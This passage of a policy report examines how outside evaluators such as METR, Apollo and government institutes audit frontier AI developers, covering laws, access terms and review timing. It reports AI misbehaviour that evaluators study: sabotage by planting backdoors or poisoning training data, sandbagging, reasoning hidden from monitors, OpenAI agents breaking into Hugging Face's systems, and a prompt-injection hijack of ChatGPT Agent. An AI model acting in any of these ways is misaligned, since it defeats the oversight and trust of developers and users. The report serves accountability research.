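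Business groups in California raised a similar objection. Citizen Portal, a site that covers public meetings, reported that Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a legislative committee that AB 1405 was "premature". She argued that a registry without objective standards for auditors would lead to uneven audits and distrust. SB 813 partly addresses her concern by requiring the state to set criteria for IVOs, but a company can choose an auditor that never applies to become one.

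Other critics think a yearly audit is too slow by itself. Brundage and colleagues would add the reviews of training runs and releases described earlier. A year is a defensible interval for the compliance audit that Illinois requires, and is in line with what Homewood and colleagues recommend. But the Act has no shorter review for when a new model or a serious incident makes the last audit out of date.

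### Notice to evaluators who lose access

Neither the European Code nor any of the state laws described here expressly requires developers to tell evaluators before reducing their access. Illinois comes closest, because it gives auditors a right to all reasonably necessary materials, but auditors may discover that something is missing only when they ask for it. An auditor's report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader could notice if this year's list is shorter than last year's. The Act does not require the auditor to list what the developer refused to provide.

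In Europe, an evaluator could complain that its access had become inadequate, and the AI Office could ask the developer why. Voluntary evaluators in the United States can rely only on their contracts. The table compares what each law or code requires.

| Instrument | Force | Interval | Event triggers | Who must learn of changes, and how soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | Yearly audit; summaries of internal-use risk every three months or on another agreed schedule | New or substantially modified models and incidents require reports, but no extra audit | The public: model changes by release, framework changes within 30 days. The state: incidents within 72 hours, a new reporting schedule in writing with no set deadline |
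| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No audit; yearly review of the framework | New or substantially modified models; incidents | The public: model changes by release, framework changes within 30 days. The state: incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | No audit | Largely as in California | Largely as in California, but incidents within 72 hours |
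| California SB 813 | Voluntary for developers; criteria for IVOs due by January 2028 | No required audit; IVOs report yearly | None for developers | The state: changes to an IVO's funding or governance, in its yearly report |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register from January 2029 | None | None for developers | No duty on developers to tell auditors of changes |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary to sign; a way to show compliance with the binding AI Act | Model Reports every six months for the most capable models; framework assessment every 12 months | Outside evaluation before a new model's release, unless exempt; updates when the case for safety no longer holds | The AI Office: updated reports and frameworks within five business days, incidents within two to 15 days |
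| FRONTIER Act and Great American AI Act | A bill and a discussion draft | No duty unless enacted | No duty unless enacted | No duty unless enacted |
| White House accord | Voluntary and unenforceable | None enforceable | None enforceable | Nobody has an enforceable right to notice |

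## How often have outside evaluators examined models under contract?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, most outside examinations of American developers are voluntary. Evaluators have examined Anthropic's and OpenAI's models many times since the start of 2025, but not on a regular schedule. The examinations took place when a company had a model to release or a risk report to share, and lasted from four days to about three months.

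### The record for 2025 and 2026

The table draws on METR's reviews and its dated list of publications, *Updates*, and on two OpenAI accounts, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) and *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). It also uses the answers three companies gave in 2025 to a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. The SecureBio figures for Astra come from NPR's reporting. A dash means these sources give no detail. For METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports, the time runs from the day METR received the material to the day it published its review.

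| Evaluator | Developer and subject | Date | Time | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, UK and US institutes | OpenAI: o3 | Before release in April 2025 | Over two weeks for the evaluator with the longest access | Early versions and launch candidates, some without refusals | OpenAI had to approve results from before the release |
| UK AI Security Institute | OpenAI: safeguards against biological misuse | May to August 2025 | About three months | Prototype safeguards, models without refusals, the reasoning of safety monitors | – |
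| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | OpenAI: ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | – | Early access, then the released product | – |
| METR | OpenAI: GPT-5 | Summer 2025 | – | The model's reasoning; answers to a checklist | METR published after OpenAI's review |
| METR | OpenAI: test methods for gpt-oss | Summary in October 2025 | Several weeks | Test outputs and details of the method | METR published a summary |
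| METR | Anthropic: pilot sabotage report | August to October 2025 | 69 days | Unredacted report, written answers, staff interviews | Anthropic reviewed the text first |
| METR | Anthropic: sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | February to March 2026 | 29 days | Unredacted report, written answers | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI: internal AI agents | February to March 2026 | Four weeks | Internal models and their raw reasoning | Companies approved the use of non-public evidence but could not edit |
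| METR | Anthropic: February Risk Report, one section | March to May 2026 | 63 days | Non-public supplement | Anthropic could redact or veto |
| METR | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | – | Before release | METR published a summary |
| SecureBio | OpenAI: Astra | 2026 | Four business days, after agreeing on five | Before release | – |
| METR | Anthropic: Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | – | Before release | METR published a summary |
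| METR | Anthropic: August Risk Report, two sections | October and November 2026 | – | – | METR published both reviews |

The list is incomplete because many evaluators never publish, and others are mentioned only in a line of a system card. METR appears most often, partly because it explains how it carried out each review.

METR's work on Anthropic has come at uneven intervals. Between 28 October 2025 and 5 November 2026, METR listed seven pieces of work on the company, including one by a staff member who spent three weeks testing its internal monitoring. That averages one every two months, but there were two gaps of about four and a half months each. During the second, from 8 May to 22 September 2026, Anthropic launched at least Fable 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 is the only one of the thirteen Anthropic launches counted earlier for which METR lists a pre-release evaluation,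 although METR also measured the length of tasks that several other Claude models could complete.

Much less is publicly documented about SecureBio's evaluations. OpenAI lists SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work with viruses, among the outside evaluations that supplemented its own testing of GPT-5. SecureBio tested Astra about a year later.

### METR's review of the 2025 sabotage report

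The best-documented case is METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways this could happen, such as planting backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of successor models.

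On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team redacted and unredacted versions of its draft. It also provided an internal team's review of the draft, samples of data from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed its threshold for dangerous autonomy. METR could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel and talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of Opus 4.

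METR then asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. One was that the model had no surprising ability or tool unknown to METR. Another was that nobody had seen the model deliberately underperform at any point in training. METR had introduced the checklist a few weeks earlier in its evaluation of GPT-5, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in the test results.

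Anthropic's answers led METR to ask for more detail in five areas:

- how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitoring
- a "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model
- how much more computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models
- whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning
- whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the evidence behind it

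The question about written reasoning mattered most. Monitors read a model's reasoning to look for bad intentions, so a model that loses reward for writing such intentions down may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic apparently had not known the right answer when it filled in the checklist. A reviewer with only a week and no chance to ask follow-up questions would probably have relied on Anthropic's first answer.

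#### What METR could not check

METR's view of how capable the models were depended partly on Anthropic's estimates of computing power, which METR could not directly verify. METR also wanted to check the company's checklist answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. That employee's account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist. One interview is very little evidence about a large company, and METR could not publish the checklist answers for others to judge.

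The redactions were a smaller problem. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether Anthropic's reasons justified removing it, whether the redactions balanced secrecy and transparency fairly, and whether any of the removed material was relevant to METR's disagreements. It found the redactions small and reasonable, and confirmed that Anthropic had marked every one in the public text. METR asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, because METR's conclusion depended on it. Anthropic added a general description that tells readers what kind of evidence METR saw but leaves out the figures.

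Anthropic also reviewed METR's text before publication under a non-disclosure agreement, and made no changes. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, with three significant and nine minor issues outstanding, down from six significant and 17 minor ones in an earlier version of the review. Anthropic had fixed many of the issues between the two versions, which is a good reason to have a reviewer, but readers of the published review cannot tell which mistakes the first draft contained.

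#### How late the review came

Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. METR's official review began 90 days later, so it could not have influenced the decision to release the model. The review appeared on 28 October, 159 days after the release, and Anthropic launched Opus 4.5 less than four weeks after that.

The delay mattered less than it might have because Anthropic had defined a range of similar future models that its argument would also cover, and METR agreed with the conclusion for that range. This is a sensible way to keep the findings of a slow review useful for longer, but it works only if someone, preferably outside the developer, checks whether each new model falls within the range.

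### The reviews of spring 2026

METR completed its second review faster than its first. According to its log of policy changes, Anthropic had promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and Opus 4.6 was the first to get one. METR received the draft on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions and published its review on 12 March. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible.

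METR's main objections were that the model might recognise when it was being tested, which would make its good behaviour in tests less reassuring, and that Anthropic had little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, from about 10% of use to nearly all.

The next review was more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic published its first full Risk Report, which covers several dangers and all its deployed models. METR reviewed the section on whether AI could automate research and development and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

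According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest possible answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at zero.

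Five employees had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. In March, METR worried that these conversations might have pressured the five to change their minds. During its second review, METR learned from Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. By returning to the same survey, METR found an error that neither it nor Anthropic had reported the first time. The delay formula treats each audit as a separate attempt, but here the second built on the first.

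#### Relying on evidence from after the release

In both reviews, METR relied partly on Opus 4.6 already being in public use. In March, it would have been less confident if the model had not been in use for weeks without a major incident. In the later review, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research.

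This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it does not help with the next release decision. A reviewer working before launch cannot observe whether anything goes wrong after release, so the developer's evidence has to be stronger. METR said it would have had to demand much more information if it had judged the February report before anyone outside could use the model.

By the time METR published in May, Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, that neither the report section nor the review covered. Readers could trust the conclusion about Opus 4.6 and still know little about the company's most dangerous model.

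#### The right to veto

Anthropic could veto publication of either spring review. METR said this was part of a pilot process and that it wanted future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing from the later review. In the earlier one, METR rephrased one minor issue to reveal less about how the model's training had changed.

METR had some protection against Anthropic suppressing its review, because the company let it say publicly throughout that the review was under way. If the review had never appeared, people would have asked why.

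METR also published two versions of each review, one based on the report as METR first received it and one that took account of Anthropic's corrections. METR (2026) recommended the original version of the May review to readers. Publishing both versions is better than the 2025 practice because anyone can see what the company changed after criticism.

METR had stronger publication rights in another project during the same months. For its joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, it gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but had no editorial control, according to METR (2026). METR therefore worked with Anthropic under a veto on one project and without one on another, so the veto was a choice the two sides negotiated rather than a requirement of confidentiality.

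### How a contract decides when evaluators return

Contracts for testing before a release rarely need to mention frequency, because each release prompts a round of testing. The developer decides when evaluators receive a model, which version they receive and when it launches, so it also decides how long they have to test. If a developer plans to hand over a model 15 business days before launch, but training finishes five business days late and the launch date stays the same, the evaluator loses a third of the testing time.

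The contract has served its purpose once the model is on sale. Unless it gives the evaluator a right to return, the developer decides whether to ask the evaluator back for the next model, and can skip a model, choose a different evaluator or stop outside evaluations altogether without breaking any promise.

OpenAI has published more about its terms for outside evaluators than most developers have. Evaluators sign non-disclosure agreements. By default, they get models and information that OpenAI intends to make public, and OpenAI grants deeper access when a test needs it. It offers to pay all evaluators, in money or free use of its models, though some decline, and payment never depends on the findings.

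OpenAI also published excerpts from its contracts. They cover confidentiality and publication, but do not set a minimum testing period, require OpenAI to provide the final version of a model, or give evaluators a right to test the next one. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so other clauses may cover these points. But the company describes "sustained relationships" with evaluators as valuable, and a right to test the next model would be an obvious way to secure them.

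The publication clauses could make changes in testing harder for outsiders to notice. Evaluators need OpenAI's written approval before publishing their work. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and its contracts treat any output of a "non-public model" as confidential, including output from versions still unreleased when the evaluator wants to publish.

Suppose an evaluator tests an early version of a model and OpenAI releases a later one that behaves differently. The early results would remain confidential after the launch unless OpenAI approved their release, so the evaluator would need the company's permission to publish a comparison showing the difference. The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an evaluator may also need permission to reveal that it got fewer days than the contract promised. SecureBio's shortened test of Astra did become public,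 so either OpenAI allowed the disclosure or its terms with SecureBio were looser.

Some of the restrictions expire. In one excerpt, most confidentiality duties end two years after the disclosure, except for trade secrets. By then, the information would be mainly of historical interest because companies replace their models quickly.

Evaluators can get around these limits by testing the model after its release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may do this independently and publish the results without OpenAI's approval. An evaluator who found a problem before the launch could repeat the test on the public version. This would not work for tests that need access to the model's raw reasoning or to a version that doesn't refuse requests, and the public would already be using the product by then.

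### Has testing time improved since 2025?

In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week for their safety checks, compared with months for earlier models. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

OpenAI later told the Future of Life Institute that its longest continuous access for an outside evaluator was more than two weeks. This does not settle the dispute, because the complaint was about the testers who had the least time. OpenAI also gave the outside evaluators higher usage limits than ordinary customers, but still capped their usage, so either the cap or the time available could limit their testing.

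Automation helps with some tests, since a computer can put thousands of standard questions to a model in a day. It helps less when an evaluator has noticed something strange and needs to design a new experiment, or is waiting for the developer to answer a question. METR's exchange with Anthropic about written reasoning took several rounds, which a faster computer could not have replaced.

Evaluators do not appear to have gained much more time for testing before a release since. Evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week in 2025, and SecureBio had four days with Astra in 2026. Both are well short of the European Code's 20 business days.

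Developers have given outsiders more time for work that does not have to finish before a launch. METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports took between four and ten weeks, and its joint assessment of four companies covered a month. These projects let evaluators ask better questions, but they don't make up for a missing or rushed outside check before the public gets the model.

### What government institutes did with more time

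The British and American government institutes work under voluntary agreements, so they also depend on the developers' consent. Both tested o3 before its release. The American institute tested the model's abilities in cybersecurity and biology. The British institute covered those areas as well as chemistry and autonomy, and it also tested an early version of the safeguards.

Later in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse under a different arrangement. According to OpenAI, the institute began its attacks in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The two teams met about once a week. When the institute found a weakness, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and the institute tried again. OpenAI built special configurations for the tests and switched off the system that would normally have banned the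 testers' accounts.

The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked against the whole system, and its work on that attack triggered so many alarms that OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker. A one-week test could have found some of the same weaknesses, but it would have ended before anyone could check whether the fixes worked.

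The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Its experts first thought OpenAI's other protections would stop attackers from exploiting them. On further analysis, they combined the vulnerabilities with a trick that hijacks an AI agent through the text it reads, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. If the experts had run out of time after their first analysis, they might have reported the flaws as harmless.

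OpenAI concludes that ongoing collaborations can achieve more than single tests before a release. It has an interest in presenting its partnerships as successful, and nobody ran a shorter test for comparison. Still, both cases support its conclusion, because the most important results came from a second or later attempt.

The arrangement makes the evaluators less independent. A team that helps improve a safeguard every week for three months will find it harder to report that the safeguard is bad. To address this, a different team could carry out the final test.

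### How often Anthropic now promises to report

Anthropic has come closest to replacing irregular reviews with a schedule. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes the situation on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. It must cover all publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports.

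At thirteen launches a year, Anthropic could launch six or seven models between two reports. The policy therefore also requires Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already publicly analysed. Anthropic must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones.

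Smaller changes can wait for the next report. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard the day after a report's coverage date, published that report 30 days later and published the next one six months after that, the public might not read about the change for seven months, and an outside review would take longer still.

#### When an outsider must review the report

Outside review is automatic only for Risk Reports on "highly capable" models. Once Anthropic has such a model, it promises to have at least one independent outside expert review its Risk Reports. Anthropic's policy also sets out a full review process with detailed rules on access and timing. Anthropic must follow that process at least when it redacts a report on a highly capable model so heavily that an outside reader could not meaningfully judge the report's conclusions.

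A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles its pace, plausibly because of research automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. A report on a model just below this very high threshold needs no outside review by default, however heavily Anthropic redacts it.

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors, has had the power to request a review in other cases. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), noted that the Trust had not done so for the August report and thought it should next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report anyway, so the company evidently commissions or accepts more reviews than its policy requires. Anthropic's website describes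 the reports as "subject to review by independent external parties", which readers could easily take as a promise that every report will be reviewed.

The full review process gives reviewers better terms than METR had in the spring. Anthropic must give them the report, with almost no redactions, within a week of its board receiving it. They may publish anything except confidential information, and that includes complaints about how Anthropic treated them. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody working on the review may have a family member, partner or housemate there. Given the personal ties METR has disclosed, this rule could exclude some of the few people with the right expertise.

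Anthropic must ask these reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving the report. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report would have met that target with a day to spare. Its next review took 63 days. Its two reviews of the August report appeared 67 and 83 days after Anthropic published it, and by the second review the company had launched four more models. If reports come every three months, a review that takes 83 days comes out just before the next report replaces the one it covers.

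#### What changed between two reports

An outside evaluation can become outdated within half a year. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". METR had agreed with "very low" in March, but for Opus 4.6, so by August its agreement applied to an earlier estimate and an older model.

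Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in the classifiers that screen for help with known chemical and biological weapons. That is close to the average time quarterly audits would take to find a problem if each audit found about a quarter of existing problems. METR's review of the February report covered only the section on automated research, not those on chemical and biological weapons, so it could not have been expected to find the gap, and reviewing the same section more often would not have helped.

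The research organisation GovAI says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. Anthropic also promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. That check would show whether a report came out on time, but not whether its conclusions were right.

### Which developers have little or no record

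Anthropic and OpenAI have the longest public records of outside evaluation. Anthropic has let METR read and criticise its arguments about risk at least five times, counting the two sections of the August report separately. OpenAI has named more outside testers who examined its models before release and has published some of its contract terms, but it has no comparable series of outside reviews of its risk reports.

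Google and Meta took part in METR's joint assessment in early 2026, but METR's list of publications contains no review or test devoted to either company. The list is weak evidence of how often outsiders have examined their models, because it also omits METR's evaluation of GPT-5, and other evaluators may have worked for Google or Meta without publishing. Still, the public has much less to read about outside examinations of these two companies' models.

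xAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. METR has had some access to xAI's models, but that is not the same as a commissioned test before a release.

The Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered that it had commissioned such tests, but explained that it "intended" to share its model with independent organisations, which it preferred not to name. It reported access of more than three weeks, longer than OpenAI's. It also selected several publication arrangements, from complete freedom to company review, without saying which applied to which evaluators. Outsiders cannot confirm these answers without knowing who the evaluators were.

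## What do evaluators inside the companies see, and for how long?

Most of the evaluators described in the last section saw a developer only when it had a model to release or a report to share. Embedded evaluators stay for weeks or months, so they can also watch the work between releases and reports. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that a METR team had started work inside the company, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The two companies use the same name for these arrangements, but their terms are very different.

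### How a long stay differs from repeated visits

A visiting evaluator mostly examines finished work, such as a trained model or a written report, and relies on documents and people's memories to learn how the company reached a decision. An evaluator who is present while the decision is being made can read early drafts, hear objections that never reach the minutes and question the engineer the same afternoon. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes embedded evaluators who can "watch models take shape in training", follow deployment decisions and speak directly to employees. The company also expects them to check that it is keeping its safety commitments, which nobody can do by testing a model through an API.

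Long stays are better at catching temporary faults. In the earlier example, a fault that lasted two months had a one in six chance of existing on the day of a yearly audit. If an evaluator spends four months of the year inside the company, the chance that the fault overlaps with the stay rises to one in two, although the overlap might be only a few days.

Being in the building may not by itself help evaluators find lasting problems much sooner. Suppose a developer has 52 areas where something could go wrong, and a resident team examines one a week, in turn, and finds 90% of the problems there. The team then examines each area once a year, so the mean detection delay is 7.3 months, the same as for the deep yearly audit in the earlier example.

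The team can find problems sooner if it learns where to look. If half of all problems lead to an employee complaint or an odd entry in an incident log, and the team follows up and finds those problems after two weeks, the mean delay falls to just under four months. Much of the benefit of working inside a company therefore comes from talking informally to staff and reading internal messages and logs, which are among the things companies are most reluctant to allow.

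### Two short stays at OpenAI

Outsiders worked inside OpenAI twice in the summer of 2026, before it had a formal programme. The first time, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they initially had two days on site, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. That was at most 18 working days between the three of them.

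The researchers had far more material than they could read. They reported that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents, which had much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. More time on site would have let the researchers check more of the agents' work, though it would not have made the agents more reliable.

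The second stay was a pilot of embedded evaluation. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, each had one researcher at OpenAI to test its system for monitoring its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found weaknesses in the monitoring system and reported them to OpenAI.

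OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had redacted, so readers could not tell whether anything was missing. The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the stay ended, and described the monitoring system as it was on or before 21 July. OpenAI had been expanding the system during the stay. Long access does little to keep the public up to date if publication takes another ten weeks.

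### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. The six METR employees have much the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but CNA reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits.

Both exclusions have ordinary justifications, since customers have not agreed to let METR read their conversations and a competitor could profit from knowing a model's architecture, the design of its network. But both kinds of information could matter to a risk assessment. Customer data shows how customers misuse the model, and without it METR may have to rely on Anthropic's summaries. The architecture would matter if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning internally, where monitors could not read it.

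METR's contact with staff appears to be much less restricted. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An employee with a concern can therefore mention it to METR during ordinary work, without having to become a whistleblower.

The publication terms are also better than those METR accepted earlier in the year. Anthropic cannot veto findings about its risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it accessed the model through an API, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text, according to METR (2026).

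Anthropic did not offer these terms from the start. Earlier in October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks then told Reuters that Anthropic had become more open. Evaluators with less expertise or a weaker reputation than METR might not have got terms as good.

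Neither CNA nor UA.News reports an end date for METR's stay. Anthropic may intend the stay to be permanent, or the two sides may not have decided how long it will last. An evaluator that doesn't know how long it will be there has a reason to avoid annoying its host, so a minimum term would make the team more independent.

#### Three tiers of evaluator

Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is so far the only evaluator in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The highest tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights.

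SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers in this area, so the case for letting outsiders criticise its work freely is strong. Yet SecureBio needs permission to publish its review, while METR, which works on other risks, does not. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards.

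Some of this caution may be because a review of biological safeguards could contain details that would help an attacker. But a right to redact those details would solve that problem without Anthropic having to approve the whole review, and it already relies on redactions in the middle tier.

### What METR learned from eleven weeks of access

METR has had little time to publish from its new position, but a separate study gives some idea of what extended access can reveal. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Their effort was equivalent to two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

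*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the study began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The access was still much deeper than in METR's 2025 review of the sabotage report, for which METR had interviewed one employee by the time it published.

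METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. An outsider could have made a rough estimate from published test scores, but would have known much less about unreleased models or how much of the speedup was due to AI.

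METR could also compare what Anthropic wrote privately with what it told the public. In the public version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

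Outside review becomes automatic for models that Anthropic considers "highly capable", and one of its tests for this includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought that those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

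#### What readers could not check

Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study. It can redact only narrower categories of information from the reports of METR's embedded team, so those reports should contain more evidence unless Anthropic interprets the categories broadly.

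McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the evidence was commercially sensitive and that publishing it would help other companies go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was studying. This is a serious argument, because a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be useful to anyone trying to do it. A company could also use it to withhold almost any evidence about its fastest progress.

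A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing the evidence. This would cost more and let more people see the company's secrets. But METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire. It calls the four organisations "embedded assessors" and describes the agreements as a first phase. The table summarises the terms reported by Mother Jones and by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A dash means neither source gives details.

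| Assessor | Length | Subject | Models and documents | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Four months, with a team of six | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons | Staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, with possible redactions of confidential information |
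| Transluce | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documentation | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | No public results about internal-only models |
| METR | – | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of model versions, records of their attempts at tasks, monitoring records | – | – |
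| Goodfire | – | Monitoring and debugging of training runs through the models' internal workings | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Its researchers work with OpenAI's | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo has the most fully described assignment. It will assess four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The first report will cover the claim about training, and the second will cover the other three. If all six people work full time for four months, they will spend about 100 person-weeks on this, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had fewer than four person-weeks on site.

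OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. It can also list the questions it could not assess, which would help readers notice if OpenAI had withheld something important.

The rules on conversations are much tighter. If Apollo hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. That rule would probably deter an employee who wanted to report a problem confidentially. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

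Asking for confirmation is reasonable, because employees can be wrong and a passing remark is weak evidence. But an official statement can be wrong too. Anthropic's first formal answer to METR about pressure on its models' written reasoning in 2025 turned out to be unreliable. Apollo would do well to treat a confirmation as a claim OpenAI is accountable for, and to keep looking for its own evidence.

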